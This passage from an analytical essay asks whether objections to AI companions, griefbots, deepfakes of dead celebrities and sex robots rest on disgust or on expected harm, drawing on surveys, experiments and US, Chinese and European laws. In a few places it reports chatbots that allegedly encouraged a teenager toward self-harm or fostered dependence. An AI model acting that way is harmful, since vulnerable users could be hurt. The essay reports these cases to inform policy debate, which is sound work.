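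"Nasty" suggests disgust more strongly than "creepy", but Ma and colleagues paraphrased the quotations to protect people's privacy, so the original poster may have used a different word. They also didn't count how many people shared this reaction. People who find chatbots repulsive are unlikely to spend time on a forum for chatbot users, so the reaction may well be more common among the general public.

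The remark about children could also express a principled objection. A young child can't give the kind of consent that an adult can, and on Character.AI a stranger can make the bot. Parents sometimes want replicas of their own children, as Oliver's parents did. In a South Korean documentary, Jang Ji-Sun interacted with a simulation of her dead daughter, Na Yeon. Someone who finds the imitation itself disgusting would probably recoil from these replicas too, but someone who objects to strangers using a dead child for entertainment might not mind a replica that the child's parents wanted.

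### Celebrity families against OpenAI

In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's new video app, Sora, posted many videos of dead celebrities on social media. OpenAI banned videos of living public figures but initially allowed videos of dead ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported that relatives of both comedians asked the company to restrict such videos.

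Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, objected to AI videos of him on several grounds. She asked people to stop sending them to her and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want" (Michigan Public, 2025). She called them "gross", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Sora MLK Videos*, and appealed to people's decency towards both her father and herself. In *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*, Smith (2025) also reports her complaint that "slop puppeteering" tarnishes dead people's legacies. Her father's wishes, her own distress, disgust and respect for the dead all seem to matter to her, and we can't tell whether any one of them alone would have led her to object.

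Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., agreed with her and complained that users were presenting her father's image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). She objected to what the videos showed, so she might accept a respectful one that her family had approved.

OpenAI paused Sora 2 videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025. Dawn's *OpenAI halts Sora 2 from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that, in a joint statement with his estate, the company accepted that celebrities and their relatives should have the final say over such imitations. OpenAI also let representatives of other dead celebrities ask it to block those celebrities' likenesses.

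This policy lets families stop videos they find hurtful or disrespectful, but only if they ask. It also lets the heirs decide, whereas participants in the Catherine survey thought a dead woman's own wishes mattered far more than her parents'. And one company's rules can't stop people from using other software. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *Robin Williams' Daughter Slams Late Actor's AI Video* (2026) reported that Zelda Williams had condemned another fabricated video of her father, which she found robotic and unconvincing, though she probably wouldn't have welcomed a better one either.

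### Do replicas disturb grief?

The most common fear is that a replica will stop someone from accepting a death. Some bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, an intense and disabling longing for the dead person. Lu and colleagues cite estimates that this happens to about 10% of people after a natural death and about 49% after a violent or otherwise unnatural one. If replicas do make it harder to recover, they may harm these people the most.

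Spitale and Germani cite a finding that nearly 96% of people keep up a relationship with the dead in some way, for example through dreams or by talking at a grave. Scientific American reports that the therapist Robert Neimeyer asks some patients to imagine a dead relative sitting beside them, healed and ready to talk. He thinks AI replicas might have a similar therapeutic effect.

A user in *Remember You* (2026), a study of people who use deadbots, compared her grandmother's replica to a crutch that could support her "for a moment". Replicas may help some people while they grieve, but others may keep relying on them after they could manage without, and it isn't clear which is more common. Spitale and Germani note that research is scarce, and cite a proposal to treat deadbots as experimental therapeutic devices until someone shows that they are safe and effective.

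Almost all of Manning and colleagues' participants worried about what a replica would do to their grieving relatives, according to CU Boulder. One feared that her brother would become addicted because no answer would ever be enough for him. Some also worried about relying too much on a replica themselves, but participants mostly thought the danger was to others. Users of AI companions similarly expect AI to make society lonelier but report little loneliness of their own. The participants may be right about their relatives, but their predictions aren't evidence that the harm occurs.

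One Reddit user warned that a bot's slightly different personality could replace memories of the real person, so that a man who had lost his girlfriend might "lose her twice". Researchers could test this by asking people to describe the dead person before they start using a replica and again a year later.

Lu and colleagues also mention Sewell Setzer's suicide as a reason to fear that griefbots could worsen a crisis. But the chatbot he used didn't imitate anyone he had lost, so his death isn't evidence about grief.

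### Deception, profit and unwanted contact

Some critics object that replicas deceive people. The AI ethicist Tomasz Hollanek says in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?* that replicas create an "illusion that a dead person is still alive". Manning and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a simulation because a researcher had told them. One said she didn't see the chatbot as a person but still called it "you". Adults who talk to a chatbot this way are no more deceived than people who talk at a grave, though a young child might be.

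There is better evidence that a replica could mislead people about the past. The volunteers cared more about whether a reply sounded like their relative than whether it was accurate, and some asked about things they had never known. If a replica used the right pet name, people could therefore find it hard to tell when it made up family history. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public web pages of 93 services, including pet memorials and general companion apps as well as griefbots modelled on people. For 44, they found little information about how closely the output followed the person's own words and records.

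People worry that companies will profit by taking advantage of customers in distress. Shi and DiFranzo found that many services advertised comfort, healing or even clinical benefits, but 40 of these did not list a crisis helpline or similar resource. For 77 of the 93 services, they found little information about how to delete or export data, so a customer who stopped paying might lose both the replica and the recordings. These findings come from public pages, mostly classified by one researcher, and some companies may offer better protection once people sign up. The findings show how exploitation could happen but don't measure how often it does. High prices aren't always the problem, since Chinese start-ups have sold basic avatars for as little as 20 yuan, or about three dollars.

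Hollanek and his colleague Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska are also concerned about people who never wanted a replica. They warn that companies could use a replica to send relatives unwanted messages and adverts, which the University of Cambridge likens to being "stalked by the dead". A family might be unable to switch it off because the dead person had signed a long contract. Popular Science's *AI ethicists warn of ‘digital hauntings’ from dead loved ones* explains that the two researchers invented three cases to explore such risks, a method called design fiction. Invented cases can reveal a risk a company has overlooked, but they are not evidence that it has harmed anyone.

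Zelda Williams's experience is a real example of unwanted contact, although the videos came from members of the public, not a company selling replicas. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose requiring consent from both the dead person and the user. That would protect someone who receives messages from a replica, but not necessarily others in the same house. Only 11 of the 93 services that Shi and DiFranzo examined described a clear process for reporting impersonation or having a replica taken down. If the widower's daughter doesn't want to overhear her mother's voice, she will probably have to ask her father to turn the replica off.

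## Do disgust and harm lead people to want different rules?

Suppose the widower's family and his neighbour each ask their representative for a law on digital replicas of the dead. The neighbour would probably want companies to test replicas on bereaved people before selling them, a minimum age for users, and a right to sue when a replica causes harm. The son would want a law against imitating anyone who had not agreed to it. Neither law would do much for the sister, who would want a ban, or at least a rule that ensures she never has to hear a replica.

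This suggests that disgust should lead people to want bans, distance from AI and products entirely free of it, such as a radio station that plays no AI music, because even a little of a disgusting thing can spoil the rest. Expected harm should lead them to want safety tests, age limits, warnings and liability, which reduce damage without giving up the benefits. Research on other subjects provides some support for the prediction about distance. The prediction about bans has less support, because in the best survey on AI, people who expected more harm were also much keener on bans.

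### Disgust and demands for protection

Most research on disgust and policy examines whether people who are more easily disgusted support different policies. *Disgust sensitivity predicts political ideology and policy attitudes in the Netherlands* (Brenner and Inbar, 2014) reports two studies with large Dutch samples, in which disgust sensitivity predicted opinions on issues related to infection and to physical or spiritual purity.

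In *The Behavioral Immune System Shapes Political Intuitions*, Aarøe, Petersen and Arceneaux (2017) link disgust sensitivity to opposition to immigration. They argue that people have unconscious defences against disease, which can lead them to avoid contact with other groups. Disgust may also lead people to avoid individual wrongdoers. A chapter by Myers (2022) in *Reacting to Wrongdoers* is titled "Harm Leads to Partner Control and Impurity to Partner Choice". Partner control means trying to change how someone behaves, for example by punishing them, and partner choice means keeping away from them. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI company might want it fined, while someone disgusted by it might only want to avoid it.

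Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. Kam and Estes reported in 2016 that easily disgusted people, whatever their politics, want more regulation of food safety. Much of that regulation consists of inspections and standards, which the hypothesis associates with harm. Easily disgusted people may therefore want more protection of every kind. Scott and colleagues' survey on modified food can't settle this because it measured support for five restrictions together, from labels to a ban.

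Some people who are easily disgusted may want more regulation of AI just because they worry about most things, rather than out of disgust. In *The Impact of Pathogen-Disgust Sensitivity on Vaccine and GM Food Risk Perceptions*, Kahan and Hilgard (2016) found that Americans who scored higher on a standard scale of pathogen disgust also worried more about flying and about lift crashes.

Disgust can also lead people to want different policies. Someone disgusted by disease might want compulsory vaccination, while someone disgusted by the idea of injecting a foreign substance might want no vaccination. A person disgusted by AI-generated fake nude pictures might want a ban on the software that makes them, or software that scans every phone for them.

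### When an offer makes things worse

Compensation is a common answer to harm. An airport that makes a village noisier can pay for thicker windows, and some villagers will then drop their objection. But offering compensation can insult people who object because they think something should not be for sale.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studied such reactions in 127 students from American campus political groups. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and legal services, and nine that were illegal or that many people considered taboo, including votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians, who generally favour free markets, felt little outrage at either kind.

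Students who felt more angry, upset and insulted were more likely to want the taboo purchases banned (a correlation of .59). Wanting a ban was slightly more strongly correlated (.65) with thinking that anyone willing to allow the purchases was cruel, irrational or crazy. None of these ratings included disgust, so a strong desire for a ban is poor evidence that someone feels disgusted.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. The table shows their average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

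| Robert's choice | Decided easily | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on the hospital's other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |

People were angrier with Robert when he hesitated, even if he saved the boy. But when he had to choose between two sick children, people were less outraged if he thought for a long time. They objected to his weighing a life against money, not to hard choices in general. The outrage scale did include disgust, but Tetlock and colleagues combined it with ratings such as "unfair" and "immoral". These ratings rose and fell together so closely that we can't tell from the experiment what disgust added.

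A larger offer can provoke more opposition than a smaller one. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises involved, but some, including 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students, treated the issue as a protected value.

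Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. One version contained only the compromise, such as Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Another added a material benefit, such as $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years. The third added a symbolic concession by the other side, such as Israel declaring that it was giving up what it believed to be its sacred right to the West Bank.

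The money made people without a protected value less opposed to the deal, but it made people with one angrier, more disgusted and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession worked better on people with a protected value. Among the students, for example, it cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half, although it did not make them more confident that the deal would succeed.

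A dispute over a griefbot is less serious than one over Jerusalem, so these effects may be far weaker for AI. But the experiments suggest that a company should be careful about offering the widower's son money for the use of his mother's voice. He might respond better to an apology for not asking her. The results are less informative about the sister, because Ginges and colleagues measured anger and disgust together.

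### Who wants to ban AI?

In 2023, 63% of U.S. adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. These figures come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which used nationally representative samples and is reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

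People could support a ban on sentient AI because they fear it, because it seems unnatural, or because they don't want it to suffer. In the same year, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. If both figures are right, at least 7% of adults wanted both to ban sentient AI and to give it legal rights if it existed. Concern for the AI would explain that combination better than disgust would.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined what predicts support for such rules in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using the answers of 1,099 people who took the survey between May and July 2023. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. They also rated three statements about slowing AI development and three about banning smarter-than-human AI, sentient AI and the data centres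 needed to train smarter-than-human AI.

The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation rise in the factor on the left. The researchers controlled for the other factors, demographics and exposure to AI.

| | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +.49 | +.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +.16 | +.12 |
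| Trust in AI companies | −.14 | +.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −.18 | −.16 |

Perceived risk predicted support for banning AI better than support for slowing it, which suggests that expected harm does not lead mainly to moderate rules. Demographics, exposure to AI and trust together explained 20% of the variation in support for bans, and adding perceived risk raised this to 46%. A ban is a reasonable response to a large enough harm, because milder rules such as warning labels would not prevent extinction.

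The survey did not measure disgust, so it can't show whether disgust also predicts support for bans. Some of the apparent effect of perceived risk might be due to disgust, if people who find AI repulsive also tend to rate it as dangerous. Bullock and colleagues warn that they can't establish cause, and that asking so many questions about risk may have influenced people's answers. The bans also concerned very advanced AI, and someone who wants to ban a machine smarter than humans might want only an age limit on AI companions.

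Participants supported slowing AI about as much as bans, with averages of 4.79 and 4.71 on a seven-point scale. But slowing AI isn't a safeguard in the same sense as a safety test or a consent form. The polls on safeguards described earlier found that large majorities wanted human control of AI and a bar on sexual chatbots for minors, but didn't establish why.

One experiment comes closer to connecting safeguards with harm. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working for a technology company whose largest AI model had come to have subjective experience. When AI researchers read that nothing was in place to reduce the model's suffering, 22% gave supportive answers and 56% were opposed. When they read that there were safeguards, 56% were supportive and 18% were opposed. Many of them therefore seem to have objected to the suffering rather than to the model's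 existence. But AI researchers are an unusual group, and people who worry about harm to an AI may think differently from people who worry about harm from one.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how autonomous a hypothetical assistant was and measured how threatened people felt by AI and whether they supported bans on advanced AI. The experiment did not measure disgust. A similar experiment could measure it and vary how repulsive the assistant was.

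### What might change people's minds?

Safety evidence doesn't address a disgust objection, and disgusted people may not look at it. Clifford and Jerit (2018) found that anxiety led people to seek information about a threat, while disgust led them to avoid it and made them less responsive to what they learned. If anxiety and disgust about AI have the same effects, the neighbour might read a report of a griefbot trial to the end, while the sister might stop reading at the description of the voice.

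Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours* that people presumed taboo acts harmed others even when the acts were described as harmless and private. In their first experiment, anger predicted this presumption but disgust did not. Anger at an AI company may therefore also make people harder to convince that its product is safe, even though their objection is about harm.

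Reframing means describing the same choice in a way that brings a different value to mind. Scientific American reports that people are more willing to accept the sale of organs when told it is the only way to prevent deaths. They are then choosing between two things they hold sacred instead of between a body and money. Similarly, people might resist an AI companion less if it is described as the only company available to a dying patient than as a cheap substitute for a nurse. Reframing should work best on principled objections because it gives people a competing principle.

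Disgust may need a different kind of reframing, which psychologists call reappraisal, in which people change how they think about the thing that disgusts them. Feinberg, Antonenko and colleagues (2013) argue in *Gut Check* that liberals reappraise disgust more often than conservatives do, which helps explain why the two groups disagree about purity. The sister might find the replica easier to bear if she thought of it as a kind of photograph album, but that is a lot to ask of someone who wants to get away from it.

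Human oversight should reassure people who fear mistakes or want a person to have the final word more than it reassures people who feel disgust. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) tested part of this prediction by asking 302 participants to consider AI in one of two roles. Their average preference for AI was 46.9 when it checked whether people were following moral rules and 34.5 when it made moral decisions itself, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general attitude to AI predicted how ethical they found its use much better than the AI's role did, so limiting that role is unlikely to win over people who dislike AI altogether.

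Chan and Kurtis have registered an experiment on judges and weapons with and without human control, which should test this more directly. Neither design shows what oversight would do for companions or replicas, where there may be no decision to review. A moderator who read the widower's conversations might catch signs of a crisis, which would please the neighbour, but the sister would probably think the monitoring made things worse.

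### An experiment on motives and rules

Researchers could test the hypothesis by extending the study of replicas outlined earlier, which would measure disgust and expected harm separately. They would randomly vary three things: whether the replica of a dead woman had a lifelike voice or used plain text, whether the evidence showed its users doing well or badly, and whether the woman had agreed to it or never been asked.

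Participants would then rate seven rules separately: a ban, a rule against playing replicas where others can hear, a label, a consent requirement, an age limit, a compulsory safety trial and a right to sue. Because people can easily support all seven, participants would also have to choose the one they wanted most.

If the hypothesis is right, the lifelike voice should increase support for the ban and for keeping replicas out of earshot, mainly among people it disgusts. Evidence that users were doing badly should increase support for safety trials and age limits, and the lack of permission should increase support for a consent requirement. If the evidence about users raised support for a ban as much as the voice did, wanting a ban would not be a sign of disgust.

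The study would have to be large. Researchers would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the voice shifted support for a ban by only 0.12 standard deviations, which is numerically the same as the coefficient for disgust in the survey of modified food.

Those who chose a ban could then say whether they would still want replicas banned if the law already required one of the other measures, picked at random. The neighbour should no longer want a ban if safety trials were compulsory, and the son should no longer want one if consent was. The sister might change her mind only if her brother had to wear headphones.

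## Which kind of objection do the laws rest on?

In the United States, state laws on AI companions mostly address the neighbour's objection, because they aim to prevent suicide, dependence and deception. Laws on replicas of the dead address part of the son's objection, because they require someone's permission. Hardly any of these laws would satisfy the sister. Disgust is easier to detect in restrictions on sex robots, but lawmakers usually justify those too by saying that the robots do harm.

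Lawmakers may also have motives they don't mention. Some statutes contain findings that list the legislature's reasons, and committee staff often publish an analysis of a bill before members vote. Both are written for the public and, in the United States, with the courts in mind. In Lawrence v. Texas (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on gay sex and held that the majority's moral disapproval was not a sufficient reason for it. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images of children, partly because the government had not shown a strong enough link to the abuse of real children.

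A senator who wants a ban to survive in court would therefore be wise to call the product harmful, whether the motive is disgust or a sincere belief that the product is dangerous. The speeches might be identical in both cases, so it helps to look at what a law restricts as well as the reasons its supporters give.

### Companions: suicide, dependence and deception

California and New York have each passed two laws on AI companions.

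| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who it protects | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | A suicide protocol, and a notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Signed, with the main duties starting in July 2027 | Under-18s | Risk assessments, time limits and no simulated romance |
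| New York, 2025 law | In force since November 2025 | All users | A suicide protocol, and regular notices that the user isn't talking to a human |
| New York, 2026 law | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Under-18s | No pretending to be human, no implied relationship and no flattery |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains no findings, so its reasons have to come from the hearings. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), Senator Stephen Padilla, who wrote the bill, calls companion chatbots "uniquely addictive" and cites the suicide of a Florida teenager. The staff add the death of the Belgian man and the case of a 17-year-old in Texas who withdrew from his family while a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. Some of these details are allegations from lawsuits, but they show what worried lawmakers.

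The analysis doesn't call love for a chatbot disgusting or unnatural. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) reports that people commonly react to such relationships with words like "unnatural", "strange" and "weird". Committee staff might avoid these words even if they agreed with them, but the scope of the bill also suggests that harm was the main concern. Trade groups wanted the bill to exclude general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which they said did not pose the same risk of deception or harm. The staff replied that people form intense attachments to those models too, and mentioned a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. If lawmakers had mainly been repelled by AI girlfriends, they could have regulated only the apps that sell them.

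The bill lost several provisions before it passed. The July 2025 version would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting and required independent audits, but the final law does neither. It requires companies to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone who suffers an injury because a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

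Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill the same month. The stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom worried that this could amount to a total ban for minors, who he thought needed to learn to use AI. He was weighing protection from harm against that need, which is the kind of trade-off a person with a protected value would refuse to make.

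In September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, which takes its name from Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines four kinds of "covered harm":

- physical or financial harm that a company could reasonably foresee;
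- severe psychological or emotional harm, if it is also reasonably foreseeable;
- a "highly offensive" intrusion on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess these harms before they release a new model. By default, they must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

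Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special rules for users known to be minors. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so those rules will probably lapse six months before the main new ones begin.

The lawmakers who passed Adam's Law did not claim to know how much damage companion chatbots do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the full effects on people, especially children, as unknown, and cites calls for more research and "meaningful guardrails". Padilla argued that the chatbots hold young people's attention to the detriment of their real relationships. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author, said in a California State Senate press release that companies design the chatbots "to create dependency". These objections are about harm, although they rest partly on caution.

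New York's law is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) requires companies to look for signs that a user is suicidal and refer that user to a crisis service. Penalties of up to $15,000 a day go to a suicide prevention fund. The definition explicitly includes romantic companions, but the law leaves adults free to have them.

Supporters of New York's 2026 law also cited deaths. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said that lawmakers had to prevent more deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul gave a similar reason when she signed the law, saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*).

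But the law restricts much more than conversations about suicide. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists features it calls unsafe for minors, including flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the AI has a relationship with the user. Even pretending to be a friend counts as a harmful feature, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026).

A chatbot that tells a 12-year-old it is her friend may make her dependent on it, or it may mislead her about what it is without harming her. People who think AI can't offer true friendship would object in either case. The word "unsafe" therefore seems to cover some objections about authenticity as well as objections about harm. The word is weaker evidence of disgust, because someone could want this rule without finding the chatbot repulsive.

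### Federal bills, Italy and China

Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The GUARD Act, which two senators introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. Its sponsors named sexual conversations and the encouragement of suicide as the dangers. States have meanwhile used existing law. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes, and Levy reports that they accused the company of hurting children and deceiving adults.

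In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Guingrich and Graziano attribute the order to concern that children might see erotic content. The authority also mentioned risks to emotionally fragile people, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for breaches that included inadequate age checks. The authority can enforce only data protection law, so it might have given much the same official reasons if its staff had found erotic chatbots disgusting.

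Luka responded by removing erotic content for adults as well. The regulator had not used the language of disgust, but some users then found that their chatbots called their suggestions gross and distasteful, as Guingrich and Graziano describe.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike interactive AI in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from designing products to make users dependent or to replace their social lives. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. These requirements resemble the American ones, but the draft would also forbid companies to offer elderly users a service that imitates a relative. That comes closer to a ban on griefbots than anything in the California or New York laws.

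The ban on imitating relatives would apply even if the relative had agreed, so a lack of consent can't be the whole reason for it. An old person who thinks she is talking to her son may be easy to defraud, and one who talks to an imitation of her dead husband all day may stop seeing other people. Either risk could explain why the draft singled out the elderly. Disgust explains it less well, since an imitation of a dead wife should be about as repellent whether her husband is 40 or 80.

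### Replicas: property, permission and dignity

Laws on replicas protect the dead person's likeness more than they protect the bereaved. The table compares two American laws with a Danish proposal and China's Civil Code.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | How long after death |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1836 (2024) | Realistic replicas in recordings and audiovisual works of people whose likeness had commercial value | 70 years |
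| New York, Civil Rights Law section 50-f | Certain uses of dead performers, and of others whose likeness had commercial value | 40 years |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Realistic imitations of anyone, if someone shares them with the public | 50 years |
| China, Civil Code article 994 | Damage to a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, among other things | No fixed period |

California and New York treat a dead person's likeness as property that people can sell or leave to their heirs. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, sponsored AB 1836, which lets the owner of these rights claim at least $10,000 from anyone who makes or distributes an unauthorized replica. The law exempts uses such as news and satire. The union had an obvious interest in protecting its members' income, but the law also lets families who don't want money refuse permission for a replica.

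New York's law originally treated some digital replicas of performers mainly as deception, and a producer could avoid liability by including a conspicuous disclaimer. An amendment that Hochul signed in December 2025 requires the consent of heirs or executors for commercial uses. A disclaimer addresses the concern that audiences will believe the performer approved, but not the objection of someone like the widower's son, who already knows that his mother didn't approve.

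Neither state's law would help him, though. His mother wasn't famous, so her likeness probably had no commercial value, and his father's program is a private chatbot, not a film or a recording. Even a celebrity's wishes matter only if the celebrity put them in a contract or will, or if the heirs respect them. Most participants in the Catherine survey, by contrast, thought the decision belonged to the dead woman herself.

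The Danish government's proposal is closer to the son's view because it covers ordinary people. Denmark's culture minister presented it as a right to one's own body, voice and face. That is an argument from dignity and consent, although the government put the rule in copyright law, which usually protects property. The proposal concerns imitations that someone makes public, so it too would not apply to the widower's replica.

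In China, a dead person's spouse, children or parents can sue over damage to that person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Qiao Renliang's parents might have used this rule against the videos of their son. The rule protects the dignity of the dead and gives relatives a way to act on their own distress, but it doesn't require anyone to ask the family first.

Bereaved users get more protection from the laws on companion chatbots, which legislators wrote mostly with other concerns in mind. California's definition covers chatbots that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. A griefbot does all three, so a company that sold one in California would need a suicide protocol. New York's 2025 law has a narrower definition, which includes only chatbots that also ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, so a griefbot that only answers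 might not be covered.

Rules for minors could affect griefbots even more. Suppose the widower's daughter used a commercial replica of her mother. Under Adam's Law, the company would have to take reasonable measures to stop the replica from claiming to understand the girl because of a special relationship with her. New York's 2026 law restricts any output that implies a relationship. Speaking as the girl's mother is central to such a replica, so the two laws may largely prevent companies from offering griefbots to children.

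Legislators may not have intended this. The Senate Judiciary Committee did quote a magazine article's question about whether people would find it easier "to retreat to a replicant of a deceased partner" than to deal with human relationships. The concern was that people would withdraw from others, though "replicant" is also a science fiction term that makes the replica sound sinister.

### Robots: obscenity, a brothel and marriage

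Childlike sex dolls are the clearest case of lawmakers treating offence as a reason to ban something. Florida banned them in 2019 as part of its obscenity law. In 2017 an English judge ruled that one was obscene, which made it illegal to import under a Victorian customs law. Obscenity law doesn't require proof that an object has hurt anyone. Courts in the United States ask whether material appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious value.

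Members of Congress also used the language of harm. In June 2018 the House of Representatives passed the Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots (CREEPER) Act, which would have banned the import and interstate transport of childlike dolls and robots. The bill never passed the Senate. Its findings declared that the dolls lead to rape, teach rapists how to overcome resistance and make sex with minors seem normal.

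The House made these claims about cause and effect with far more confidence than the research allowed, in a bill whose acronym described its subject as creepy. No good trials had tested whether the dolls increase abuse, reduce it or make no difference. The risk may still be real, and legislators might reasonably refuse to wait for proof when the possible victims are children, but the bill's findings presented the harm as a fact rather than a risk.

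Houston's 2018 measure concerned a more ordinary kind of sex robot. A Canadian company planned to open a showroom where customers could pay to try its dolls, and newspapers called it a robot brothel. A Christian group that campaigns against sex trafficking collected thousands of signatures, arguing that the business would increase demand for prostitution and damage relationships. Mayor Sylvester Turner said it wasn't the kind of business he wanted in the city. In October the city council voted to ban businesses from letting customers have sex with humanlike devices on the premises.

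The council left the company free to sell the same dolls for use at home. If dolls teach men to treat women as objects, a man who owns one should be affected more than a man who rents one for an hour. So the rule fits Turner's objection to the business better than the campaigners' predictions. But the council may have had little choice. In 2008 a federal appeals court had struck down a Texas ban on selling sex toys, so a ban on selling the dolls might have failed in court too.

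Some states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Utah's 2024 law forbids the government to grant personhood to AI, bodies of water, land, plants, the weather or nonhuman animals. Idaho and North Dakota have similar laws. Few people find rivers disgusting, so the lists suggest that these lawmakers were defending a moral order in which only humans, and the organizations they form, count as persons, rather than acting out of disgust. They may also have wanted to stop environmental campaigners from winning legal rights for rivers, as campaigners have elsewhere.

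A 2025 Ohio bill would go further by declaring that AI systems aren't sentient and barring them from owning property, running companies, or marrying a human or another AI. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, said he was more worried about programs gaining a spouse's powers over money and medical care than about weddings with robots. He also wanted people to remain responsible for what their AI systems do.

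A legislature can keep people responsible for what an AI does without mentioning marriage. One bill that the Governor of California (2025) announced with SB 243 prevents developers and users from avoiding liability by claiming that an AI acted autonomously. Ohio could also deny AI a power of attorney directly. The ban on marriage therefore adds little protection against the damage Claggett described, and a principled objection based on a belief about what marriage is would explain it better. Some of the bill's supporters may also find the idea of an AI spouse revolting, but nothing in the bill's text indicates this.

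### An older case: human cloning

Human cloning is an example of a technology that provoked widespread revulsion before anyone had used it. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, governments and international bodies moved quickly to ban human cloning, even though it had no victims yet.

Official objections to human cloning have rested on safety and on human dignity. In 1997 a commission that advised President Bill Clinton concluded that trying to create a child by cloning was unacceptable at that time because it wasn't safe. It proposed a ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The same year UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, declared that reproductive cloning was contrary to human dignity. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34 for a declaration that called on countries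 to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. Neither declaration had an expiry date.

The commission's reason is a harm objection that better techniques could remove, while the UN's reason could still apply even if cloning were perfectly safe. So, to the extent that revulsion shaped these documents, they expressed it as a concern about dignity at least as often as a concern about harm. The US House of Representatives voted to ban human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never agreed. Senators disagreed mainly about whether to allow cloned embryos for medical research, which might have saved lives. Very few defended using cloning to produce children.

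The laws on AI companions differ from this in almost every respect. Lawmakers acted after specific deaths, and they chose protocols, notices and age limits. None of the four state laws forbids adults from having an AI companion.

### Is disgust restated as harm?

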